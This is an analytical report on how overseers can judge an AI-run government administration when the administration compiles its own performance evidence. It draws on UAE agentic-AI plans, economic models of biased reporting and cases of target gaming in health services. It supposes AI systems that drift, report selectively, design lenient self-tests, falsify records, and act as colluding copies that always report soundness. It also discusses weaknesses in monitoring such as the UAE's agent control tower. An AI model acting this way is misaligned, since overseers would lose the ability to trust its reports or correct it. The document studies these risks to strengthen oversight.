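# Judging whether to remove an AI-run administration when it produces the evidence about itself

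## What is the problem, and how close are governments to it?

A government that hands part of its administration to AI systems normally keeps the legal power to take the work back. The officials who hold that power may one day have to judge whether the systems still do what the law requires. They would turn to performance figures, case files and internal analyses, as ministers and legislators do now when they judge an agency with human staff. But if AI systems run the agency, they may have produced all of this evidence about themselves.

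In this report, the *administration* is the AI systems, with any remaining staff, that carry out a government function and keep its records. The *overseer* is whoever has authority to keep, correct or remove the administration, such as a minister, a legislature or a court. *Drift* is a growing gap between what the administration does and what its lawful instructions require. American political scientists have written about "bureaucratic drift" in human agencies since the 1980s. The *removal decision* is the choice between keeping the administration and taking the function away from it.

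Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Even when it follows its instructions, 2% of its decisions wrongly deny people something the law entitles them to, which affects 20,000 people a year. Once it drifts from those instructions, the share rises to 4%, or 40,000 people. These figures are invented, but they show why drift can be hard for ministers to notice. The agency still decides a million claims a year, no more slowly than before. If it refuses 300,000 claims in a normal year, drift raises that to 320,000, and a minister could easily attribute the rise to a change in who applies. Spending falls slightly, which the finance ministry may welcome.

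### From an event to a briefing

Information about what happens to a claimant passes through several steps before it reaches a minister. A case record describes the event, a statistic counts many such records, and an analysis explains why the statistic changed. A briefing condenses the analysis for a minister with little time.

*The Algorithm Said No*, a June 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian, recalls an old Indiana case that shows how much information can be lost when an event is first recorded. In 2009 the state's automated system cut off benefits for Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed a recertification appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Judging by the decision, the record apparently included the missed appointment but not the reason for it. Official statistics would count a case like hers as one more closure for failure to comply.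 An analyst who sees such closures rise may reasonably conclude that stricter checks are removing ineligible people, and the briefing will pass that conclusion on to senior officials. Even if everyone who handles the matter after the first record works carefully, they cannot learn about the hospital stay from the documents they have.

In an agency with human staff, different people usually handle these steps. A caseworker who knows about the hospital can tell a supervisor, a union or a newspaper. In an AI administration, AI systems could handle every step after the event. One could take the claim and write the file, others could count the files and explain the trend, and another could draft the minister's page. All of these systems could use the same model.

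A *self-report* is any figure, file or analysis that comes from the administration being judged. *Independent evidence* is evidence whose selection, recording and interpretation the administration cannot influence. Evidence can fail this standard in ways that are easy to miss. If a university surveys claimants honestly and analyses the answers well, but draws its sample from a list of approved claims supplied by the agency, the administration has still influenced the selection, and the survey will miss the people whom the agency wrongly refused. By contrast, the hospital's admission record would have been independent evidence about Omega Young if someone outside the benefits system had looked for it.

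A figure can measure an *output*, which is what an agency does, such as deciding claims, or an *outcome*, which is what changes in the world, such as people being fed. When the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates reviewed a year of digital government in September 2026, its figures included more than 308 million digital transactions, 15.8 million app downloads and a 92% satisfaction rate on priority services, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Transactions and downloads are outputs. Satisfaction is closer to an outcome, but the rate can be high even when a small group is seriously harmed. In the benefits agency, a wrongful denial counts as a completed decision, and the claimant may apply again and add a second, so an agency that has drifted may even look busier.

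### Delegation to a system that keeps the books

Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of delegation. A *principal* gives a task to an *agent*, who is supposed to act on the principal's behalf, and the principal has limited information and limited control. The overseer is the principal here and the administration is the agent. (The technology industry uses "agent" in a narrower sense, for an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. "Agentic AI" usually means several such systems working together towards a goal that a person has set, which is roughly the definition in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 post by a working group of government officials.)

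In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examine whether each assumption of the standard principal-agent model fits AI. The model assumes that the principal cannot watch the agent work and must infer performance from outcomes, which bears directly on the removal decision. Wuttke et al. argue that AI makes the agent's work harder to observe, because even administrators with technical training find the systems hard to interpret. If the administration also keeps the records, judging it by outcomes becomes less reliable too, since the overseer learns about those outcomes through the agent.

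The model also assumes that agents are self-interested and will shirk unless someone gives them a reason not to. Wuttke and colleagues replace this assumption with what they call functional misalignment, in which an AI system's outputs depart from the principal's goals because of biased training data, a badly specified model or a vague objective. They hold that AI systems lack intentions. That may not be true of every system, but functional misalignment can occur without intentions.

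They also warn of dependency, since delegation becomes harder to reverse as governments cut their own administrative capacity. The cuts weaken the evidence too, because the staff who leave are often the people who could have looked at a file and seen that it was wrong.

### Honest error, selective reporting and falsification

A self-report can mislead an overseer in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

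*Honest error* means that the administration reports what its records and methods support, but the records or methods are wrong. *Selective reporting* means that every figure it publishes is true, but it leaves out the ones that matter. The benefits agency might publish its average decision time and the satisfaction of people it has paid, but not how often appeals succeed. Economists have formally modeled what a listener can learn from a biased reporter. *Falsification* means that the record itself is untrue, as when the file shows that a claimant never sent a payslip that actually arrived on time.

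An AI-run administration can produce misleading evidence about itself even if its systems are reliably honest. Suppose the benefits agency drifts because its systems start to treat a late document as a refusal to supply one, which the law does not allow. To check quality, the agency has a system re-examine a sample of files and count the wrongful denials. If that system makes the same mistake about late documents, it will not count any of the 20,000 extra denials as wrongful. The agency will then report, in good faith, a wrongful-denial rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%.

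The agency would also have reported 2% if there had been no drift, so the report cannot help anyone tell whether drift has occurred. An overseer who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of drift before reading it should think the same afterwards. Nobody has lied, so a test for lying would not help either.

An overseer can uncover an honest error more easily than a falsification, because a truthful administration will give a true answer to the right question. An overseer who asked how the systems treat late documents would quickly find the fault, but would have to know to ask. Michigan's MiDAS system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, as The Contrarian recounts. In Texas, legal aid lawyers traced thousands of wrongful refusals to the state's automated eligibility system. The piece is a polemic against automated welfare,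 but its account of these failures doesn't depend on any system having tried to deceive. According to the piece, litigation brought failures like Michigan's and Indiana's to light years late.

### How far practice has gone

No government is yet wholly in the position described here. Several have moved towards it, at different links of the chain.

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most extensive plans. At a Cabinet meeting in April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. A report by the state news agency WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI will support decisions, make operations more efficient and "even evaluate results". The Cabinet also approved a policy that makes digital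 records the official source of core data on government services. The government plans to assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology, although they are also the people who would have to report that it had gone wrong.

Later announcements involve more senior levels of government. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reported in May that teams under the Cabinet's framework are to set targets and choose the indicators for efficiency and productivity. In September the Cabinet launched an "AI Advisor" made up of 32 AI assistants, which analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on how decisions are carried out, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), experts from a national training programme stress that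 the system will not replace ministers' judgement. It still matters here because that judgement depends on the information ministers receive.

The offices supervising the project are also adopting agentic AI. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reported that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, whose minister chairs the national committee for the project, and the Presidential Court, whose chairman oversees it, each plan to move 75% of their own work or services to agentic AI. In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists among its targets a 90% improvement in the "quality and accuracy of government outputs". Somebody will have to measure accuracy without relying on the systems that produced the outputs to know whether that target has been met.

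The UAE has responded to worries about control with what its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, calls an agent control tower. He told a World Economic Forum panel in October that every AI agent in the federal government must connect to the tower, which logs each action the agent takes and each "thought" behind it (Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* has the fullest account). In WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), he describes "an audit that is done by agents and an audit done by humans". This is more than most governments have announced, and a complete log would help an investigator. But it falls short of independent evidence, because the tower belongs to the same government that runs the agents, and AI does part of the auditing. The log also begins only after the event, so if Omega Young's case had passed through such a tower, the log could have shown a system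 correctly applying a rule about missed appointments. It is also unclear whether anyone can trust the log itself as a record.

The UAE is also keeping agents away from the decisions that matter most in the benefits example. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes Al Olama as saying that no agent may make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point". Officials mapped all government services and judged that about 30% carry too much risk for AI at present. The first four agents, which The National described in May, mostly help staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. One technology executive in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought the 50% target was achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were still constrained.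 The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* points to the country's lack of democratic checks and limited press freedom, which also make it an imperfect model. Elected overseers elsewhere would receive complaints from sources that Emirati ministers largely lack.

In democracies the movement is more piecemeal, and much of it concerns benefits. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which Universal Credit claims to review, while staff make every decision on those claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Even this modest role affects the evidence, because error figures from those reviews describe the claims the model chose and are a poor guide to the rest. American states that face federal penalties for food-stamp payment errors are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan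 applications, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported in November. In New Zealand, a bill that went to its first reading in May would allow automated decisions on any benefit, according to *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) by the Green Party, which opposes the bill.

Staff cuts may push governments towards relying on AI systems' reports about their own work faster than any strategy does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop (having a person check or approve what an AI system does) is "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He said officials would have to let the tools "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’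 due to cuts*). His conditions were minimal privileges for the agents, a sound framework for managing risk and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. He was giving his own view, mainly about IT security, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent could do to a network, but officials could not use them to check whether its report about a claimant was true.

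## How much can an overseer learn from a biased agent's reports?

An official who relies on AI systems to report on their own work needs to know how far to discount those reports. Since the early 1980s economists have modelled a similar problem, in which one party has information, another must act on it, and the two sometimes prefer different actions. The models assume a capable listener, and Little's (2023) overview of persuasion models covers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Real officials will often fall short of that standard, so the results are safer to read as limits on what a careful overseer could learn.

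*Bias* in these models is the gap between the action the agent would choose and the action the overseer would choose if both knew the facts. It doesn't require a motive. If a ministry kept renewing the AI systems that made themselves look good in their reports, it could end up with systems whose reports lean towards renewal, even if none of them wanted to survive.

### When talk is free

*Cheap talk* is a message that nobody can verify and that the sender can send without expense or penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. An agent observes the state of the world and sends a message to an overseer, who sees only the message and then acts.

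Suppose an overseer must decide what share of a benefits agency's caseload to leave with its AI systems. The right share is θ, a number between 0 and 1. The administration knows θ, but before any report the overseer thinks every value equally likely. If the overseer chooses a share a, the overseer's loss is (θ − a)² and the administration's loss is (θ + b − a)². The administration therefore always wants a share that is b above the right share. If b = 1/20, the difference is five percentage points.

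Although this disagreement is small, the overseer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the administration's figure, because the administration would inflate its report to match. Suppose the right share is 40% and the administration prefers 45%. If the overseer subtracted five points, the administration would report 50%. If the overseer subtracted ten, the administration would report 55%.

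Less precise messages can still be credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) the agent in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval the state lies in. The overseer then chooses the midpoint. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, finds the cut-offs by noting that an agent whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Otherwise agents just to one side of it would switch. In this example the condition reduces to

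θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, reaches an equivalent condition by solving the equation in full.

At b = 1/20 the agent can send three distinguishable messages but not four, with cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15 (about 13% and 47%). The messages amount to "low", "middle" and "high", and the overseer responds by leaving the systems 7%, 30% or 73% of the caseload, respectively. These reports still remove about 81% of the expected squared error that the overseer would face with no report. "High" covers more than half of the range, so the overseer learns least when the news is good. A poor result is easier to believe, since an agent that wants more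 work has little reason to invent one.

A larger bias quickly reduces what the agent can convey. At b = 1/10 only two messages remain, and at 1/4 or more there is only one, which conveys nothing. These are best cases, because there is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the messages have no connection to the state and the overseer ignores them.

Asking follow-up questions helps only a little. Wolitzky describes a scheme by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan for an agent with bias b = 1/10. The agent first reports whether the state is above or below 1/5. If it reports above, a lottery that neither side can manipulate gives it a 5/9 chance of also reporting whether the state is above or below 2/5. An agent that sees a state below 1/5 prefers to say so at the start, because claiming otherwise risks a vague report that leads to an action far from the one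 it wants. The scheme leaves the overseer with 36% of the expected squared error it would have without any report, compared with 37% for the best single report.

### Talk when the choice is to keep or remove

The overseer can only keep or remove the administration, so if the administration always prefers to stay, its reports have no value for that decision. If a message made the overseer more likely to keep a sound administration, one that had drifted would send it too. Every message in use must therefore lead to the same chance of staying. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Whatever the administration reports, the overseer will act on its prior belief, keeping the administration if it thought drift unlikely and removing it if it thought drift likely. A longer report doesn't change this, because a drifted administration could send the same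 analysis as a sound one.

The result changes if the administration would itself accept removal in bad enough cases. Suppose its wrongful-denial rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10%. The overseer wants to remove it if the rate is above 4%, and the harm from a wrong decision grows in proportion to the rate's distance from 4%. Without a report, the expected rate is 5%, so the overseer would remove the administration. Now suppose the administration prefers to stay at any rate up to 7% and to hand over the work at any higher rate. The overseer can then infer a rate between 7 and 10% from the report "remove us" and a rate between 0 and 7% from "keep us". The average rate in the second case is 3.5%, so the overseer keeps the administration.

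Listening leaves the overseer better off, although the rate is above 4% in three out of seven cases where the administration stays. The benefit disappears if the two sides disagree too much. If the administration accepted removal only above 9%, "keep us" would imply an average rate of 4.5%, and the overseer would remove it regardless. In this example, the administration's reports are useful only if its limit is below 8%. A government could ask developers to build systems that accept replacement when they perform badly. This would make the systems' reports more informative, provided the overseer knew roughly what their limit was.

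An agent that always wants to stay can also give useful information about comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an administration that ran both housing and unemployment benefits, and was about to lose one of them, could credibly report which it handled worse if it valued both equally. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. If the administration slightly preferred to keep housing, it might report that it handled unemployment benefits worse even if that were false.

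### Reports that somebody can check

In *verifiable disclosure*, the agent can withhold a message, but somebody can check any message it does send. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed this case in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can report or conceal any piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law punishes false advertising. A buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

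Suppose an agency's wrongful-denial rate is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5%, and an outside body can confirm the figure if the agency releases it. The agency wants the overseer to believe the rate is low. If agencies stayed silent whatever their rate, the overseer would expect 3%, so an agency at 1 or 2% would gain by releasing its figure. Once those agencies disclose, silence implies an average of 4%, so an agency at 3% will disclose too. Silence then implies 4.5%, so an agency at 4% will also disclose. Only an agency at 5% has nothing to gain, and the overseer can therefore conclude that a silent agency's rate is 5%.

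This inference depends on the overseer knowing that the agency has the figure. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that it fails if the agency may lack the data, because the overseer can't then tell an agency hiding a bad figure from one that has no figure. If there is an even chance that the agency never measured its rate, agencies with rates of 4% and 5% stay silent, and the overseer should read silence as a rate of about 3.4%. An overseer who removes agencies with rates above 4% would therefore keep a silent agency, even one that knows its rate is 5%. If the chance of missing data is only one in ten, the overseer should read silence as a rate of about 4.3% and remove the agency.

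So it matters who decides what gets measured. An administration that has never counted successful appeals can truthfully say it has no figure. If the law requires the count in advance, and an outsider confirms each year that it exists, the overseer can again treat a refusal to release it as a sign that the number is bad.

The outside body must also be able to check the figure against evidence beyond the administration's own case files. Otherwise the administration could disclose everything it holds and still leave the overseer with a false rate.

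### Tests that the agency designs

A biased agency can mislead an overseer even if it reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what to investigate and must report the outcome in full. Its example is a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order before presenting the results to a judge. An agency that designs its own evaluation is in the same position.

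Suppose the overseer initially believes there is a 30% chance that the agency is sound and a 70% chance that it has drifted. The overseer keeps the agency if soundness is at least as likely as drift, so without a test it would remove the agency. With a perfectly accurate test, it would keep the agency 30% of the time. The agency would be kept more often with a test that always passes a sound agency and also passes a drifted one with probability 3/7.

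Out of 100 such agencies, 30 are sound and 70 have drifted. The test passes all 30 sound ones and 30 of the drifted ones, and fails the other 40. An agency that passes is equally likely to be sound or drifted, so the overseer keeps it. The agency therefore stays 60% of the time, even though the overseer knows the prior and the design of the test. The overseer gains nothing from the test, because following it leads to the right decision in 70 cases, the same number as removing all 100 agencies.

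Such a test could look respectable. The agency might re-examine thousands of files and report every number correctly, but leave out claims with late documents, where most of its wrongful denials occur. To judge the result, the reader would need to know what share of drifted agencies would also have passed, and a report on a single agency's test rarely includes that.

The overseer can make more accurate decisions by committing to a higher standard beforehand. If the agency knows that it can stay only when soundness is at least 80% likely, the test that gives it the best chance of staying passes all 30 sound agencies and 7.5 of the 70 drifted ones. The overseer is then right in 92.5 cases out of 100. But this works only if the overseer keeps the commitment. An overseer who receives a result that makes soundness 70% likely will be tempted to keep the agency anyway, and an agency that expects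 the overseer to give in will design an easier test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. An administration that runs its own tests may be able to do both. Suppose a drifted agency has a 3/7 chance of passing a test. If it could run the test five times in private, on a fresh sample each time, and report any pass, it would have a 94% chance of getting at least one. A reported pass would then raise the probability that the agency is sound only from 30% to 31%.

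*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the model to reports from an official body that the sender sometimes controls, without the listener knowing when. In the benefits agency example, there is some probability that the administration can replace the test result with a pass. If that probability is at most 3/7, the agency can compensate with a stricter test and still stay 60% of the time. Above 3/7, even a perfectly accurate test cannot make a pass persuasive, and the overseer removes the agency every time, so an administration that wants to stay would gain from a test it cannot tamper with.

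### The cost of lying and the power to audit

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies cases between cheap talk, where lying has no direct deterrent, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Kartik points to three deterrents: audits that lead to penalties, the effort of falsifying figures, and an aversion to lying that experiments have found in people. In his equilibria, nearly every agent exaggerates. The listener expects this and corrects for it, so an agent who told the truth would seem worse than it was. The listener can still infer the true values of low-value agents from their claims, but agents near the top cluster on the highest claims and can't be fully told apart. As the deterrents grow stronger, reports come close to the truth.

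The effort of falsifying reports and an aversion to lying could each deter an AI administration more or less than they deter human staff. A manager needs time, and probably help, to falsify a year of case files, whereas a system that already writes the files could produce consistent false ones with almost no extra effort. But developers can train systems to be honest, which could work like a strong aversion to lying if the training remains effective in the situations that matter.

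Penalties for lying are hard to use here because removal is already the most the overseer would normally do. If a drifted agency expects to be removed for admitting the drift, it loses nothing more by lying and getting caught, and the lie may go undetected. An overseer can give it a reason to admit the drift by treating admission more leniently. Suppose an agency that admits drift keeps half of its functions while the overseer corrects the fault, and one caught lying loses them all. An agency that cares about how many functions it keeps will then do better to admit the drift if an audit would expose the lie more than half the time. The drawback is that an agency that deserved removal keeps half of its functions.

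An audit can improve an overseer's decision more after a good report than with no report at all. In the 0.3 example, an overseer with no report would make the right decision 70% of the time, so a perfect audit would raise accuracy by 30 percentage points. After a pass on the agency's own test, the overseer is right only half the time, so the same audit raises accuracy by 50 points. A fail settles the matter without an audit. The test therefore reduces the number of agencies to audit from 100 to 60, even though it does not improve the decision by itself. An agency that expected an audit after every pass would have less reason to design the test this way.

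What the auditor looks at also affects how the agent behaves. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2014), in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, model two successive decision-makers, such as an outgoing party that knows the state of climate science and an incoming party that does not. The second can look at the policy the first chose or commit to hearing only its message. If the first party wants higher emissions under both governments and knows that its successor will draw conclusions from its policy, it has two motives to set emissions too high: it likes high emissions now, and they suggest to its successor that high emissions are justified. When the disagreement is large enough, the second party does better by promising not to look, although Anderlini and colleagues note that politicians can rarely make such a promise believable. Auditing is better if each side wants more only while it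 is in charge, as when managers enjoy perks they would deny their successors, because the two motives then roughly cancel out.

Observing an administration's actions can similarly give it a reason to distort them. If the overseer judges soundness by the approval rate, the administration can approve or refuse claims to produce the expected rate, and claimants bear the consequences. (The multitask model covers a related response, in which agents neglect duties that nobody measures.) It would be safer to have outsiders decide a random sample of claims afresh, which tests the underlying state. In the model of Anderlini and colleagues, the second party never needs to run such a test, because a first party expecting one would choose the policy that suited it best, and that choice would reveal the state without a test. This works only if the overseer can reliably observe the administration's actions,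 which it cannot do if the administration also keeps the record of them.

### More than one informant

An overseer might ask two systems and compare their answers. Krishna and Morgan studied this in another model, where two experts report in turn on a single question. They found that a second expert adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Lu (2017) studied several advisers who may observe the truth with some error, and required the equilibrium to hold up under a wide range of beliefs about that error. The decision-maker then learns only part of the truth, and the best advisers have small, opposite biases.

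An overseer can learn more if the state has several dimensions. Wolitzky describes Marco Battaglini's result that two senders whose biases point in different directions can reveal everything if each reports only on the aspect in which it has no stake. For example, if one system wants a larger budget for deciding claims and has no preference about appeals, while another wants more money for appeals and has no preference about decisions, the overseer can ask each about the other's field. The result also requires every combination of reports to be possible. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that full revelation can fail when the possible states are limited, such as by a fixed total budget, because a sender can then gain by understating the other's needs.

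Two copies of the same model are poor candidates for this scheme, since they may well share the same bias and make the same mistakes. The overseer could also remove both systems whenever their reports differ. Neither then gains by lying alone, so honest reporting can be an equilibrium. But if the overseer is inclined to keep them, both do better by always reporting that all is well, and two copies might settle on that without communicating.

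Informants outside the administration are more promising because their interests often differ from the agency's. A claimants' union may exaggerate wrongful denials while the agency understates them. This is close to the arrangement Lu's results favour. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins used similar models to study what legislators can learn from complaints.

### Do the assumptions fit an AI administration?

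All of these models give the agent definite preferences, and most assume that the overseer knows them. The overseer in the first example could interpret "high" because b was known to be 1/20. This assumption is roughly right for a human agency, since ministers have a fair idea of how officials feel about budgets and job losses. What an AI administration's reports are biased towards is much less clear, and the bias may differ from one task to the next. The functional misalignment that Wuttke and colleagues describe could make a system too harsh on late documents and too lenient on undeclared income. A new version of the system could suddenly change either tendency, and an overseer who had learned to correct for the old bias would then apply the wrong correction.

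It is also possible that the systems have no bias in favour of staying. If so, their reports could be far more informative than the keep-or-remove result suggests, and an overseer who ignored them would lose good evidence. But the people around the systems may still be biased. For example, an Emirati minister who is assessed partly on adopting agentic AI quickly has a stake in which indicators and tests the ministry chooses.

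An overseer who is unsure whether the systems are honest can let h be the probability that they report the true state, and assume that otherwise they always report soundness. If the overseer starts out 30% confident that the agency is sound, a report of soundness makes soundness more likely than drift only if h is above 4/7, or about 57%. If h is 90%, the report raises the probability of soundness to 81%. If the overseer starts out 90% confident, only a report of drift could change the decision, and systems that always report soundness will never produce one.

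The models also assume that the agent knows the state, but the system in the late-documents example was honest and mistaken. So h has to be the probability that the systems are honest and can also detect the drift in question. The overseer cannot get h from the current report, because a sound agency and a drifted one that always claims to be sound would send the same report. The overseer could estimate h roughly from how often earlier reports matched outsiders' measurements, at least until the next version of the AI model arrived.

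## What happens when agencies are judged on figures they compile themselves?

Ministers have long judged agencies with human staff on figures the agencies compile themselves. Occasionally an outsider has also measured the same thing, and the gap between the two results gives some idea of how far to trust a self-report when an agency's future depends on it.

Two laws describe how such gaps arise. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the first while studying Britain's attempts to control inflation through the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, quotes him as writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger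 the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

Goodhart's law is about correlations that break down once they are used as targets. Suppose benefits offices with fast decisions have also tended to make correct ones, because well-run offices do both. If the ministry starts to reward speed, offices can speed up by checking less, and speed stops being a sign of accuracy. Under Campbell's law, the service itself may also suffer, so claimants could end up worse off than if nobody had measured speed.

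### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that this can happen even if every measurement is accurate. In their multitask model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others.

A simplified version has two tasks, deciding claims quickly (effort x) and checking evidence carefully (effort y). Staff take satisfaction in both, worth 3 per unit of effort. The ministry can measure only speed, and adds a bonus of b per unit of effort on it. The effort costs staff (x² + xy + y²)/2, where the xy term means that working harder on one task makes the other more tiring. Staff increase each effort until its marginal cost equals its reward:

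x + y/2 = 3 + b and y + x/2 = 3,

which gives x = 2 + 4b/3 and y = 2 − 2b/3.

Without a bonus, staff put 2 units of effort into speed and 2 into checking. With a bonus of 1.5, they put 4 into speed and 1 into checking. With a bonus of 3, they put 6 into speed and stop checking. The ministry's measure would then be triple what it was without a bonus, and staff would truthfully report that they were working harder.

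Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task is hard to measure, the principal may do best to pay a flat wage and not reward the measurable task. Bevan and Hood summarise the model as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent significant distortion.

An administration that stays in office only if its figures are good has a reason to favour whatever those figures cover, just as it would if good figures earned a bonus. Developers could give an AI administration the same priorities by tuning its systems to do well on the published indicators.

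### Four ways to meet a target

An agency under pressure to meet a target can improve the service, shift effort away from unmeasured work, reclassify cases, or invent data. English health organisations did all four in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published yearly star ratings of these organisations, which numbered about 600 by the middle of the decade. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. Much of the data behind the ratings came from the organisations themselves.

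Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours, and many probably did get faster. Bevan and Hood report that 69% of patients surveyed in 2002/03 said they had spent less than four hours there, and 77% in 2004/05. Hospitals did not compile that survey, so the rise is reasonable evidence of real improvement. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they were there, though that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

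One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its staff recorded 25 patients who lost their sight over two years as a result, which is probably an undercount. Another target required hospitals to put emergency patients in a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and reclassifying them as beds. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

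A minister who knows only that an agency met its target can't tell whether it improved its service, shifted effort from other services, reclassified cases or invented data. The evidence for each is in a different place. A survey of users can confirm a real improvement. Shifted effort shows up in services without targets, and reclassified cases add to the count in a neighbouring category, such as beds in hallways. Detecting invented data usually requires another record of the same events, although careless falsification can leave a pattern in the data.

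### The pile-up at eight minutes

Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The government made this a key target for their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls fell unevenly as response times lengthened in trusts with honest records, but jumped at eight minutes in trusts that had altered theirs.

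An analyst testing for a pile-up needs the time of every call, because the overall percentage hides the pattern. The analyst counts the calls in each one-minute band, sets aside the bands on either side of the limit, and uses the remaining bands to estimate how many calls those two should contain. Suppose a trust reports 1,000 calls, of which 760 were within eight minutes:

| Response time | Calls reported | Calls expected from a smooth decline |
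|---|---|---|
| 6–7 minutes | 140 | 140 |
| 7–8 minutes | 180 | 120 |
| 8–9 minutes | 40 | 100 |
| 9–10 minutes | 80 | 80 |

There are 60 more calls than expected just below the eight-minute limit and 60 fewer just above it, so somebody may have moved about 60 calls across it. Moving them back reduces the share within the limit from 76% to 70%, so the trust misses its target.

The analyst still has to rule out innocent explanations. Clerks who round times to the nearest minute create spikes at seven and nine minutes too. Staff may also work faster as a limit approaches, which makes the true times bunch below it. Researchers found a milder peak at four hours in emergency departments, and some of it could have come from staff hurrying to treat patients near the limit. To test these explanations, the analyst could compare the pattern with calls that have no time limit, or check the reported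 times against a clock the trust doesn't control.

The test works only if the falsifier alters cases near the limit and leaves the rest alone. If the trust had taken a minute off every call, the 100 calls that actually took between eight and nine minutes would have moved below the limit. The trust would have reported 80% within eight minutes, a larger overstatement than 76%, yet the counts would still have declined smoothly. An AI system that writes every record could alter all of them as easily as a few.

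The test also misses changes made before the clock starts. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and a trust that put calls it would struggle to reach in time in a lower category would not have had to alter any times. In the benefits agency, wrongful denials have no numerical limit around which falsified figures could cluster, so even crude falsification might leave no spike.

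### A second measurement in Phoenix

An insider's allegation led to the exposure of false waiting times at the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the military. In 2014 a retired doctor alleged that 40 veterans had died while on the system's waiting lists, according to Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix VA Investigation*. A VA official had said there was "no evidence" of a secret list.

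The department's inspector general, an internal auditor legally independent of its managers, checked how long a statistical sample of 226 veterans had waited for a first primary care appointment. The average was 115 days, whereas the Phoenix hospital had reported 24, according to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014). The investigators found that 85% had waited more than the recommended 14 days, compared with 43% in the hospital's figures.

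Schedulers could hide a long wait by changing the recorded date that a veteran had requested. If a veteran asked for an appointment on 1 March and the first free one was on 1 June, a scheduler could enter 1 June as the requested date and record a wait of zero days. Investigators found that supervisors had pressured schedulers to alter waiting times, which counted towards bonuses and pay rises. An analyst might have noticed an unusual number of zero-day waits, but a clinic with plenty of free appointments would report them too.

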